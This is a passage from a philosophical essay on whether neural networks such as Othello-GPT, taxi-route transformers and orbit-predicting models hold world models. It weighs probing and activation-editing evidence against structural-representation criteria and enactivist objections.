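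The way a network is trained may explain some of the inconsistency. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict several tokens ahead. This made the activations more similar for different routes that shared a destination and next position. On a street-like graph, their average similarity rose from 0.22 with ordinary next-token training to 0.32 with four-token prediction. But multi-token prediction can also teach a network moves that don't exist. In a minimal model that learned only the paths A→C→E and B→D→E, training on two steps strengthened a connection from A to D, because both C and D lead to E. Adding penalties that tie the predictions to the actual intermediate states raised the similarity to 0.38. Zhong and colleagues report that this method also produced legal routes more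 often and made routes more robust to disturbance.

### Planners whose outputs and activations disagree

Networks trained on good routes or good play may learn more than their predictions show. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) found evidence of this in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* by testing both outputs and activations. They trained Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, to write plans for two kinds of problem. In one, an arm stacks blocks, and it can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and nothing is on top of the block. In the other, aeroplanes deliver packages.

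Some versions of the model were trained on the shortest plans and others on random sequences of legal actions. Nearly all the plans they generated for new problems of the same size were valid. The researchers stopped each plan at a random step and checked whether the model gave every legal next action a higher probability than every illegal one. Models trained on random actions passed for about 80% of plans, while those trained on the shortest plans passed for only 4% to 19%. Yet linear probes distinguished legal from illegal actions almost perfectly in both kinds of model.

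So a model can encode that an action is legal and still give it a negligible probability, which is a reason not to infer too much from the low scores of the taxi and championship networks. But the probes for the state of the problem were less successful, recovering whether the arm was empty but doing poorly on which block was on top of which. The legal actions depend on how the blocks are arranged, so a model that worked them out from a full internal picture would probably encode the arrangement better than this.

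Emami and colleagues trained the models on problems with three to five blocks and also tested them on problems with six to ten. The model trained on plain random actions never reached the goal on the larger problems, although the researchers could still use probes to identify which actions were legal. They didn't edit the activations, so the study supports the view that the models track legality, but not that they use this information in planning.

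### What a network carries over to a new task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network uses its supposed world model when it learns something new. In the earlier game with two columns, researchers might give a network the answer 1 for LR, without explaining the rule, and then test it on RL. If the network relies on the board position, it should output 1 again, because both sequences produce the same one.

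For Othello, the researchers assigned 0 or 1 to each board at random, trained the network further on 100 examples and recorded its answers for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 different assignments. One score measures how consistently a network answers for sequences that lead to the same board, and another measures how well it distinguishes different boards. Both scores are 1 for a network that works perfectly from the board and 0 for one that ignores it.

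A transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. An untrained transformer given the same examples scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello had improved neither score. In the other four designs tested, learning Othello raised the first score but lowered the second. The networks had apparently learned to treat some different boards as the same.

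Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were treating boards with the same legal next moves as the same board. When they trained a network to write out the board, it often got some discs wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. In the test with random answers, every network design they examined was more likely to give two different boards the same answer if those boards had the same legal moves, and the differences were statistically significant.

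This looks hard to reconcile with Othello-GPT, which passed the distinction test, including on boards with the same legal next moves, and from which a linear probe recovers nearly every disc. The later study trained new networks, and its random-answer test used only openings of up to ten moves, so its results may not apply to Othello-GPT. But both findings could also be true of the same network. The answers to a new task come from the last layer, and by then an Othello network has turned the board into a list of legal moves. With a little extra training, the network may learn to use that list more easily than the board in the middle layers. If so, it uses the board for the task it learned first but doesn't readily use it for others.

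### Orbits without gravity

The same study tested whether a network that predicts the movement of planets has learned Newton's laws. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to give the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law says is

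F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The network's force predictions were poor even for our own solar system. To find out what rule it was following, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. For one sample of solar systems, it returned a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Four other samples gave four other formulas, none like Newton's. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model that was given the true masses and positions.

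A planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass when its sun is far heavier, which could make the test unfair. The extra training therefore included two correct forces from each test orbit, so the network only had to learn how the force changes with distance. A repeat of the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass also didn't recover Newton's law.

The network therefore doesn't seem to contain Newtonian mechanics in a form that it can apply to new questions. But predicting an orbit doesn't require Newtonian mechanics. Kepler did it by describing the shape of the path, without a theory of force, and a network might likewise track each planet's ellipse and its position along it. As Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, the method can test only for a world model that researchers specify beforehand, so a network that fails the test for Newton's model might still have Kepler's.

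### Partial models and the case for representation

These failures count against the idea that a network that predicts well must have a single coherent model of its world and apply it to everything. The taxi network trained on shortest routes gives excellent directions but has nothing that works like a street map. A person who can direct visitors from the station to the museum may likewise be unable to draw the town or help when a road is closed.

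However, the argument against anti-representationalism requires only that the network track and use some states, even if it has no complete map. The edits to Othello-GPT's board still provide evidence of such states, whichever local rules computed them. Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, a world model can be causal without being complete.

The evidence from the taxi networks is weaker. A probe can find the current intersection, but Vafa and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses that information. They could have changed the decoded position to another intersection and checked whether the next directions fit the streets there. If the directions fit, the network would be using a record of where it is, even though it has no consistent map of the city.

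Brooks allowed partial models, so he would mostly accept this evidence. The taxi results even support his view that a system can succeed at a task without a general model of its surroundings. Incoherence doesn't help radical enactivists in the same way, because a single state that was true or false of one disc or one street corner would be as much of a problem for them as a complete map.

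## Whether decoded board states are structural representations

Kenneth Li, who led the first Othello study, explained its result with a story that Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz retell in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Two friends play Othello near a window and call out their moves. A crow outside can hear them but can't see the board. After many games, the crow starts calling out moves too, nearly all of them legal. One of the players inspects the crow's perch and finds two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that shows the current position. He chases the crow away and rearranges some of the seeds. When the crow comes back, it calls out a move that is legal only in the rearranged position.

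After that, it is hard to deny that the crow keeps track of the game. But the story is persuasive partly because the seeds lie in a grid, where neighbouring seeds correspond to neighbouring squares. This makes the layout look like a map, and maps meet Ramsey's challenge. Suppose instead that the crow kept its seeds in 64 jars scattered around the garden, and had learned which combinations of jars go with which calls. Swapping the seed in one jar would change its calls in exactly the same way. The edits to Othello-GPT are like swapping a seed, so they don't show whether the network has anything like the grid.

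### Sensitivity and success

Williams assumes that structural correspondences can sometimes ground representation and asks what would show that they do so in a language model. Identifying a correspondence isn't enough, because correspondences are easy to find. The system must also exploit the correspondence, and Williams, drawing on Shea, divides this requirement into two questions.

Causal sensitivity means that later processing depends on the relations among the inner states. In one of Shea's examples, neurons differ slightly in colour, and their colours happen to mirror some relation among things in a person's surroundings. Nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour, so the colours don't represent anything.

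Success relevance means that the system does better because those relations match a particular target. Distances between activation patterns in a frog's brain might, by chance, mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to the distances between its activation patterns, their match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

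Many experiments don't address the first question because they edit a single activation and watch the output. This tests whether the model is sensitive to that activation, but a structural representation requires sensitivity to relations between activations. Williams's best example of evidence for such sensitivity is a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick of how language models name capital cities. When a model answered a question about Poland, certain layers added a vector to its activations. The model produced "Warsaw" with the vector and "Poland" without it. When the researchers added the same vector while the model processed other prompts, it tended to change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". Often the edit only moved the correct city up the model's ranking, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

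Williams speculates that the model computes the offset from "France" to "Paris" in activation space and applies it to "Poland". If so, its processing depends on a relation between two points. But the layers may instead have learned one fixed operation that turns any country into its capital, which wouldn't require comparing points.

### What counts as success

Whether a match explains success depends on the system's task. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but for a while hardly anyone hears about it. People go on writing that the capital is Warsaw, and so does the model. It now fails if its task is to name capitals, but still succeeds if its task is to predict the next word of human text.

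Williams chooses between these descriptions by looking at what training rewarded. He takes the idea from Shea's account of animals, in which a behaviour's success conditions come from the outcomes that helped to establish it. Frogs snap at small black flying things, but the habit lasted because those things were usually food, so a frog that swallows a pellet has failed. Pre-training changes a language model's weights only according to how well it predicts the next token, so it doesn't discourage the model from producing a false continuation when that is the most likely one. A model with no further training therefore has the task of predicting probable text.

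Chatbots go through another stage of training, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. People can reject an answer because it is false. Williams concludes that models trained this way can acquire tasks that involve describing the world accurately, which is an additional reason to expect them to develop states that correspond to it.

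The Kraków case is also a problem for this conclusion. Raters who hadn't heard the news would prefer "Warsaw", so the feedback directly rewards agreement with the raters' beliefs. Williams could reply that those beliefs are usually true, and that this is part of why the feedback shaped the model as it did, much as the fact that flies are food explains the frog's habit. That reply seems fair for common knowledge, but weaker for matters on which raters are often wrong.

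The task of predicting text doesn't determine what a model represents, because the model may use facts about the world to make its predictions. To continue a passage by someone who knows little geography, it could start from the real capitals and adjust its answer away from them, or it could rely only on which names tend to occur together. Williams proposes testing this with cases where the real capital differs from the most common pairing, such as Australia, which people probably mention with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Researchers would adjust the activations at some layer to fit the real capitals more closely, then to fit the common pairings instead, and compare how much each change improves the model's performance.

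Chen and colleagues' edits to the locations of cities fall short of this standard in two ways. They scored GPT-Neo on whether it named the correct country, but it had only been pre-trained, so they should have scored it on predicting text. They also never tried edits that fitted a rival structure.

### Sixty-four detectors

Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move, so on Williams's account its task is to predict probable moves. In random games the probable moves are the legal ones, so there is no gap like the one between Warsaw and Kraków. If an edit makes the encoded board differ from the real one, the network predicts moves for the wrong board and does worse at the game in progress. Its success therefore depends on the encoded discs matching the actual ones.

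An obvious alternative is that the network's states match only the statistics of the transcripts. The edits that produced unreachable boards are evidence against this, because such boards never appear in the transcripts, so there are no statistics on what follows them.

The evidence for causal sensitivity does not establish that the network uses a map of the board. Nanda and colleagues flipped the encoded disc on D5 by moving the activations along the direction for that square. This changed what the network encoded about one square, but not the relations among the 64 squares' directions. The results show that later layers respond to the state of each square, but they would be the same if the network had 64 separate detectors, each tracking one square, and a set of rules for combining them.

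In the edits, the effect of flipping D5 depends on the discs around it, but this does not show that the network uses relations between its states that mirror the board. A system can combine several states without using any such relation. For example, a lock may open only when three particular switches are up, wherever on the wall they are mounted. Similarly, Othello-GPT's line-detecting neurons combine the states of C5, D5 and E5 because their weights pick out those three directions, and nothing in the edits suggests that it matters how the directions lie relative to one another.

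The information that these squares form a line must still be somewhere, presumably in the weights. A defender of maps could therefore say that the connections mirror the board, since squares in a line feed into the same neurons. Similarly, strong connections between cells in the rat's hippocampus correspond to closeness between places. This is probably the best structural reading of the existing evidence. However, Ramsey denied that weights represent anything. The comparison with the rat is also imperfect. Williams describes several models of route planning in which the rat's brain uses its place cells offline to find the shortest way to a goal, so the same connections serve many journeys. In Othello-GPT, each line-detecting neuron responds to its own fixed patterns.

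### The grid in the probe's directions

There is some evidence that the directions themselves are arranged like the board. Li and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the dimensions along which a set of points varies most, to reduce their probes' directions to three dimensions. The directions then formed a shape resembling the board. Beckmann and Queloz repeated the analysis in two dimensions on Nanda and colleagues' linear probes. At the seventh layer, the directions for neighbouring squares lay next to each other, and the rows and columns formed rough lines.

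Beckmann and Queloz give several replies to a sceptic who compares the board in Othello-GPT to the jet streams in a climate model. Someone with the right classifier could find jet streams in the climate model's output, although no variable in the model stands for one. One reply is that the network's directions for the squares form a grid. The network could have scattered them at random, as an ordinary program might store one square at memory address 1000 and its neighbour at 5000, and find neighbours by applying rules to their coordinates. To Beckmann and Queloz, the grid suggests that the structure of the board is present in the network's representations.

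The grid is weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues also trained probes on random projections of the moves, without a trained network, and the directions those probes found showed a fainter, more jumbled version of the same layout. So the method may produce part of the grid by itself, probably because neighbouring discs often flip together, which makes similar weights useful for predicting both. A flat plot also shows only two of the 512 dimensions. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge the problem with random projections, and add that they haven't tested whether the network uses the layout. Until someone does, the grid could be a property the network doesn't use, like the hue of neurons in a brain.

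Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, holds that a set of states whose structure mirrors something in the world has an "analogue" format, but is a structural representation only if computations act on the relations between the states. An analogue format can be useful even without such computations, because if similar states stand for similar things, a little noise causes only a small error. The only effect of a grid among Othello-GPT's directions might be that noise makes the network confuse neighbouring squares rather than distant ones.

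Mallory proposes the attention head as an operation that does use relations, since it compares vectors by their dot product, which grows as they become longer or better aligned. This doesn't help much with the decoded board, because attention compares what the network holds at different positions in the sequence, and all 64 squares of the current board are encoded at a single position. The tokens for the moves are more promising. Yuan and Søgaard found that the vectors for nearby squares cluster together there too, and a head could use that closeness to decide which earlier moves matter. The network might then use something like a map to handle moves, but only detectors to encode the board.

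### An edit that would decide

To find out whether the layout matters, researchers would have to change the relations among the squares' directions without changing what the network encodes about any square. A small example shows that this is possible. Suppose that activations have three dimensions, that a disc of mine on C5 contributes (1, 0, 0), and that one on D5 contributes (0, 1, 0). Later layers read C5 from the first number and D5 from the second. The two vectors are at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. Now add 2 to the third number of each:

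(1, 0, 2) · (0, 1, 2) = 4, and 4/(√5 × √5) = 0.8

The vectors now point in similar directions, but their first two numbers and both readings are unchanged. If D5 had received −2 instead, the cosine would be −0.8. The arrangement of the squares can therefore change while every reading stays the same.

In Othello-GPT, the linear probe uses at most 192 directions, three for each square, so researchers could use the remaining 320 or more of the 512 dimensions to change the layout of the squares without changing the decoded board. For example, they could move C5 close to G2 and away from its neighbor D5. If the network began to predict moves that would be legal with C5 and G2 side by side, it would be using the layout as a map. If it went on predicting the same legal moves, it would not be using the layout, and the case for 64 separate detectors would be strong.

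A general decline in performance would tell us little, because the free dimensions may carry other information the network needs. As a control, researchers could make changes of the same size that preserve the angles by copying the existing arrangement into those dimensions. They could also loosen the grid gradually. Given Williams's question about success, we would expect errors to increase as the match got worse.

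Patel and Pavlick (2022) ran a comparable experiment with colours, though they changed prompts instead of activations. As Yetman (2025) describes it in *Representation in large language models*, they gave a GPT model 60 examples pairing a colour's numerical code with its name, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole colour space, which made every code wrong but preserved the relations among the colours, the figure was 36%. When they shuffled the codes at random, it fell to 13%. The model's success evidently depended on the relations and not on the individual pairings. Nobody has yet shown this for the squares in Othello-GPT's activations.

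Even a clear result would leave open which square a given direction in the network stands for, because structure alone can't determine this. Turning the board through 180 degrees leaves its starting position and all its lines unchanged but moves C5 to F4, so a layout that mirrors the board mirrors the turned board equally well. Goldstein and Levinstein grant more generally that structure by itself may not fix what a state refers to. The direction for C5 does differ from the one for F4 in that it covaries with the disc on C5. So a map in the network would have to rely on covariation, which detectors also rely on.

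### Offline use and error

Gładziejewski's account of structural representation also requires offline use and error detection, and these conditions are hard to apply to the network. A system uses a structure offline when it isn't interacting with the target, but Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves and never interacts with a board. When it generates a whole game by feeding each predicted move back in as input, its encoded board presumably follows a game that exists nowhere else, so the encoding is about as decoupled as a state can be. Yet the network doesn't try out moves on that board before choosing one, the way the hiker tries out routes on her map.

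As for detecting errors, when Li and colleagues flipped a disc at the fifth layer, the next layer restored its true colour. That layer may have corrected the error, or it may just have added its own estimate, based on the earlier moves, without registering any mismatch. After training, the network receives no signal that its board is wrong. Requiring error detection is probably too strict in any case.

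### Whether maps and detectors differ in kind

All this assumes that a map really differs from a set of detectors. Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro (2020) argue that the difference is one of degree. A thermometer is a standard example of a detector, but its states also have a structure. Higher columns of mercury go with higher temperatures, and the gaps between the heights mirror the gaps between the temperatures. Nirshberg and Shapiro also argue that maps and detectors face the same two problems of explaining how content can have a causal role and saying which of several possible contents a state has.

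Facchin (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing*, uses the overlap to argue against representation. He argues that all detectors resemble their targets structurally and guide action through that resemblance, and that some can also be used offline and detect errors, so they meet every condition for being structural representations. Ramsey had argued that detectors are mere causal relays, like firing pins; Facchin compares structural representations to capacitors. If Ramsey is right about detectors, meeting the conditions can't be enough to make something a representation.

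If Facchin is right, even a successful edit to Othello-GPT's layout wouldn't show that the network represents the board. He takes a similar view of a simple neural network that controls robots and lets them cope with their surroundings. The network is a generative model, meaning that it predicts sensory input, and philosophers often describe such models as structural representations. Facchin argues that neither its activations, its connections, nor the network as a whole is a vehicle of content, and that it only gives the robots a practical skill.

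One can accept the overlap and draw the opposite conclusion. Robert Rupert and Marc Artiga, whose arguments Facchin discusses, deny that detectors fail Ramsey's challenge. If detectors meet it, structural representations can meet it too, and Othello-GPT's 64 detectors would already be representations. But thermostats and governors may then have representations as well, which makes the conclusion about the network less interesting.

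Another reply adds a condition that detectors don't meet, and Mallory's requirement is a natural choice. A thermometer is in only one state at a time, so nothing in it can compare the column at 18 degrees with the column at 22. A map has all its dots on the page at once, and the hiker compares the distances between them. Corey Maley (2026) rejects Mallory's distinction between analogue and structural representation, but the distinction seems to capture a difference that Facchin's overlap leaves out.

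I doubt that it marks a difference in kind, however.

A simple robot with a light sensor on each side can steer towards a lamp by turning to whichever side is brighter. Its steering depends on a relation between the two sensors that mirrors a difference in brightness between two places. The robot therefore meets Mallory's requirement, though few people would say it has a map. A map has many more parts and relations and serves many more purposes. Nirshberg and Shapiro have this sort of difference in mind. On that view, the edit described above would show how map-like Othello-GPT's board is, but would not move it across a sharp boundary.

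### Criteria that don't require a map

Other philosophers set conditions that 64 detectors could satisfy. Jacqueline Harding (2023) requires that a representation carry information, be used in a task and be capable of misrepresenting. She also proposes a control in which an edit aimed at one property should leave the outputs of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Li and colleagues built something similar into their method by changing one disc while holding the rest of the decoded board fixed. Karvonen's chess edits were less selective, since deleting one pawn blurred the encoding of others.

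Othello-GPT carries and uses information about the board, so the difficult criterion is misrepresentation. A disc edited in the activations is an error only if the activations ought to match the real board. Williams points out that Harding gets this standard by stipulating the network's task, whereas Williams looks for it in the network's training. The two approaches agree for the network trained on random games but differ for the one trained on championship games. If a researcher stipulates that the championship network's task is to make legal moves, any legal prediction counts as a success, but training rewarded that network for predicting what strong players do.

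Yetman drops misrepresentation altogether. He holds that a state R represents a feature z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary. He measures the information as

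I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z)

where H(R) is the average uncertainty about R, and H(R|z) is the uncertainty that remains once z is known. The measure is symmetrical. Suppose a disc is equally likely to be mine or yours, and a two-valued state matches its owner 90% of the time. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.47, so the state carries about 0.53 bits. Anything above zero satisfies the condition, which leaves the other three to do most of the work.

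Yetman is confident that Othello-GPT represents the board, because the linear probe shows that the information is available for the network to use, and editing that information changes the network's moves. He takes no position on whether language models represent features of text or of the wider world.

Yetman argues against requiring misrepresentation on the grounds that accuracy alone doesn't explain success. A driver who reads a good map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, and a map that shows only the highways correctly will serve someone who stays on them. Both points seem right, but they don't show that a representation needn't be capable of error, since the second map is still wrong about the side streets. Dropping the requirement also means counting cases as representations that Yetman wants to exclude. He lists feedback loops like van Gelder's as a way of coping without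 representations. Yet the arms of the steam governor carry information about the engine, the valve exploits it, and the engine runs steadily as a result, so the arms seem to meet all four conditions.

He tries to refute the view that language models look up stored answers, which he considers the only serious alternative to representation. Othello-GPT's success on openings missing from its training data is good evidence against a look-up table. But van Gelder and Brooks never proposed that intelligent systems work by looking things up, so refuting that idea doesn't weaken their position.

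Yetman also criticises Harding for tying representation to a single task. A map of Toronto, for example, helps its owner get from any point in the city to any other. Othello networks have more trouble meeting a standard that requires usefulness across many tasks. In Vafa, Chang and colleagues' experiments, learning to predict Othello moves didn't make a transformer any better at using the board in a new task. Harding could say that such a network represents the board for predicting moves but not for the new task. Yetman could say much the same, since he allows that a behaviour's robustness depends on the task and setting, but his account would then be nearly as task-relative as Harding's.

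Goldstein and Levinstein's five conditions for representation are information, causal effect, selection, supporting ordinary patterns of reasoning, and mirroring the structure of what is represented. Much of their evidence for information and causal effect comes from Othello-GPT, but their evidence for structure comes from work on colours and directions in other models. Their survey therefore doesn't show that any single network meets all five conditions. They are also cautious about Othello as a world model, because its rules resemble a grammar that permits some sequences of moves and forbids others.

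Goldstein and Levinstein accept that these conditions come in degrees and that even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may meet some of them to some extent. They think the case for language models is much stronger because these models meet the conditions more fully. If Othello-GPT had only 64 detectors, its case would be somewhat weaker on their account, whereas on Williams's account the layout of the network's directions wouldn't represent the layout of the board, however well each direction tracked its own square.

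## The enactivist reply that board states are structure without content

Radical enactivists think that neither a map of the board nor 64 separate detectors in Othello-GPT could be a representation. On their view, the network has a structure that matches the game and controls its output, but nothing in it is true or false of a board. If they are right, it doesn't matter which of the two the network contains.

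Other critics from the embodied and enactive traditions give different reasons for not crediting these networks with understanding. Some object that the researchers supply labels such as "mine" and "yours". Others say that any meaningful structure comes from human practice, or that a network can't mean anything because nothing is at stake for it.

### Board states without truth or falsity

Neither Hutto and Myin nor their followers seem to have applied the argument to Othello-GPT. The nearest attempt predates the network. Wallis (2021), in *An Enactivist account of Mind Reading in Natural Language Understanding*, used radical enactivism to rethink systems with speech interfaces, not to examine states inside a trained network. He and his colleagues had built a "cheat" into their systems to fake knowing what people had in mind. The enactivist idea that people directly perceive one another's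 intentions led him to reconsider the cheat as a clue to how human conversation works.

The argument extends easily to the encoded board, however. The encoded board covaries with the game and guides the output, but covariation isn't content. Memory is a close comparison, because the encoded board is what earlier moves have left behind in the network. According to *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it* (Neumann, 2026), Hutto claimed in 2023 that memory traces need no content, since reactivating a trace is just reactivation. By the same reasoning, earlier moves leave a trace for square D5, later layers respond to it, and the explanation is complete without content.

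Neumann answers that people couldn't engage with the world in a sophisticated and continuous way without content. Othello-GPT doesn't support this answer. If its states lack content, then a system can track 64 changing squares for a whole game without content, which makes it harder to argue that sophisticated activity requires it. Neumann could use the network as evidence for this requirement only by first showing that its states have content, which is the point in dispute.

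### What training penalises

A better answer starts from how the network came to have these states. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz consider the requirement that a real concept have correct and incorrect uses, by a standard independent of what seems right to its user. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can assess the user. Others, including Millikan, think the state must have the function of representing something. Beckmann and Queloz hold that language models meet both conditions, because training selects states for their effects and so gives them functions.

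Their example is a feature that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The feature activates when text in any of several languages mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, or when an image shows the bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This looks like a concept applied to the wrong thing, but Claude learned from text that people wrote, so Othello-GPT is a cleaner case.

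The network's training penalty applies only to its predictions. Suppose that ten moves are legal. In a random game each is equally likely, so the best the network can do is give each a probability of 0.1. Its penalty is then −ln 0.1, about 2.30, whichever move comes next. Now suppose that it encodes D5 wrongly, and therefore gives a probability of only 0.001 to one legal move and 0.099 to an illegal one, while still giving 0.1 to each of the other nine legal moves. Its penalty is still 2.30 nine times out of ten, but 6.91 when the tenth legal move comes up, so the average rises to 2.76.

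The training program changes the weights only in ways that lower the penalty, without ever checking the encoding of D5. Weights that keep this encoding matched to the game lower the penalty. The encoding therefore persisted because matching the game led to success, which is the kind of history that Millikan's theory requires of a bee's dance.

### What an edit adds

Researchers edit the network after training, when its weights no longer change. If they flip the encoded disc on D5, the network predicts moves for a board that isn't in play, and it isn't penalized for doing so. Li and colleagues scored these predictions against the edited board, and the network did very well, but the same predictions were bad by the standard of its training. So an edit changes the network's predictions but doesn't by itself supply a standard of correctness. Someone who wants to call the result an error has to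 get that standard from elsewhere.

Training can supply that standard, but it can't show which states the network's success depends on. The edit does, because the predictions follow the encoded disc and not the actual one. Together, training and the edits make a good case that the state has the function of matching the disc on D5, that it fails to do so after an edit, and that the predictions go wrong for this reason.

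Hutto and Myin could accept all of this. Roberts reports that they find no basis for the idea that content has causal effects and thereby explains intelligent behaviour. An edit changes activations, which are physical causes on anyone's view. Similarly, the contraceptive pill contains a synthetic version of a hormone whose level is high in pregnancy, and the body responds by not releasing an egg. Evolution shaped this response, which would be appropriate if there were a pregnancy. Few people who say that the pill tricks the body into thinking it is pregnant mean that the blood contains a false claim.

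Unlike a hormone level, which is a single quantity, the network combines the states of many squares. To explain which predictions will change after an edit, researchers have to say which square each state goes with and how the rules relate the squares. A radical enactivist can consistently call this a larger and better organised set of functions, but that is no longer the claim that the network has only covariation, because the network's states, unlike tree rings, can fail to perform a function.

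Whether failing in this way counts as being false depends on whether having the function of matching something is enough to have truth conditions. Millikan's defenders think it is, but Hutto and Myin disagree. The edits provide a new and very well documented example, but no new reason to accept either answer.

### The experimenter's labels

In *Rejecting Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) object to a different step, the claim that the layers between a neural network's inputs and outputs learn symbols of their own. They begin with the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Whoever sets one up decides what each 1 or 0 stands for. In a trained neural network, people assign meanings only to the inputs and outputs. Beckmann and colleagues argue that researchers who find symbols in the layers between are bringing in a philosophical assumption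 that the technology doesn't support.

Engineers might reply that these inner states are demonstrably useful as representations. They often use the activations that one network produces for an image to solve another task. Beckmann and colleagues answer that the activations are "representations for the scientist". Each list of activations belongs to one particular image rather than to a general property, and nobody can perfectly reconstruct the image from the list. The list's usefulness shows that it contains relevant material, but that material may not divide into parts that stand for things.

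Beckmann and colleagues propose to describe networks in terms from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as it appears to the person who has it. Maurice Merleau-Ponty wrote that past experiences settle into habits like sediment. Similarly, each training example shifts a network's weights slightly without leaving a separate record, and all the weights then take part in processing a new input. They also cite Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that what people have learned about a city shows up in how it looks to them, and denied that they find their way around it with an internal map.

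Dreyfus's account suits someone who can see the streets, but Othello-GPT has no board to look at. But the best answer to the objection about labels is that researchers can choose the wrong ones. Li and colleagues labelled the discs black and white, as anyone watching a game would, but linear probes worked well only with "mine" and "yours". If the labels existed only in the researchers' interpretation, both sets should have worked about equally well. The edits confirmed that the network's predictions depend on the distinction between "mine" and "yours".

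The objection still has some force against using the words "disc" and "square" for what the network represents. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which treats Othello-GPT as a case of understanding, describes what connects the network to the board, including a convention that maps each token to a square and a fixed rule for working out the position from a sequence of moves. The network is not given the convention or the rule.

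If 64 lamps, each off, red or blue, replaced the board and changed by the same rules, the transcripts would be identical, and so would a network trained on them from the same starting weights. Nothing inside the network would make its states about discs rather than lamps. A computer program generated the random games, so their "discs" were entries in its memory, which weakens the reply that the states are about discs because the actual transcripts came from Othello. The labels therefore seem to match the distinctions the network makes, but to be more specific than the evidence allows about what those distinctions concern.

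### Beckmann's two papers

Pierre Beckmann was first author on *Rejecting Cognitivism* and later wrote *Mechanistic Indicators* with Matthieu Queloz. The two papers seem at first to contradict each other, because *Rejecting Cognitivism* opposes the interpretation "according to which artificial neural networks encode representations of external entities", while *Mechanistic Indicators* finds that Othello-GPT internally represents the external state of the board.

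Much of the difference comes from an empirical premise. In 2023, Beckmann and colleagues relied on the premise that a network's processing apparently could not be broken down into interpretable steps. They wrote that a decomposition into operations on symbols "seems nowhere near", and they thought this opacity resembled that of human habits. Beckmann and Queloz argue from the opposite finding. Linear probes recover the state of every square on the board, although the network could have encoded the board in a way that no simple probe could read. They also discuss methods that separate overlapping features in large language models, which researchers used to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

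The later paper's features are directions in activation space, many of which share the same neurons, and it allows that some correspond to no human concept. These findings don't revive the Turing-machine view that the earlier paper attacked, because someone could accept them all and still deny that networks manipulate symbols as a Turing machine does.

The papers disagree about who uses the representations. If later layers depend on the encoded board, it isn't a representation only for the scientist, and this causal role is one of Beckmann and Queloz's main arguments. They also treat the choice of labels as a problem that careful work can reduce. A probe trained on texts about politicians may detect people in general, or politics, unless researchers choose contrasting examples well. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, researchers checked that other bridges and landmarks activated it less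 strongly.

The later paper, *Mechanistic Indicators*, does not answer the phenomenological argument. *Rejecting Cognitivism* sets aside the question of whether a world exists independently of experience, and so avoids describing cognition as a relation between inner states and outer things. *Mechanistic Indicators* assumes that relation. It gives readers who were persuaded by the opacity of networks a good reason to change their minds, but not those who were persuaded by Merleau-Ponty.

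### Structure from human practice

Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* (another version is titled *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*), argue that language models owe their abilities to patterns in the way people use language. They asked GPT-3 a survey question about the Covid pandemic, and it replied that it had been more anxious and had been having intrusive thoughts about the virus. Although GPT-3 had not lived through anything, its answer is typical of what people wrote.

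Durt and colleagues think that much of meaning lies in common patterns of use, which leave traces in written text. They compare a language to a glove that many hands have shaped and that now guides any hand that slips into it. On their account, a model can learn these patterns from text and produce sentences that make sense to people, because people supply the rest of the meaning when they read. This explanation doesn't require the model to have a mind, or assume that it handles only the form of language and not its meaning.

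In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt distinguishes context from "co-text", the surrounding words. He argues that a model transforms only co-text, but that co-text can make up for the missing context remarkably well because human sense-making has shaped its patterns.

This objection explains the maps and dates in Llama-2 well, since Llama-2 learned from text written by people who knew where cities are. It doesn't apply to Othello-GPT, which learned from random games. If it were the only objection, Othello-GPT would be a clear counterexample.

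A more general version of the reply doesn't depend on where the data came from. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can challenge and ask the speaker to justify. On this view, what an expression represents depends on its place in this practice, so an inner model can't be the source of meaning. Fenoglio writes, "A world model is a representation without a practice", and argues that making the model richer brings it no closer to meaning.

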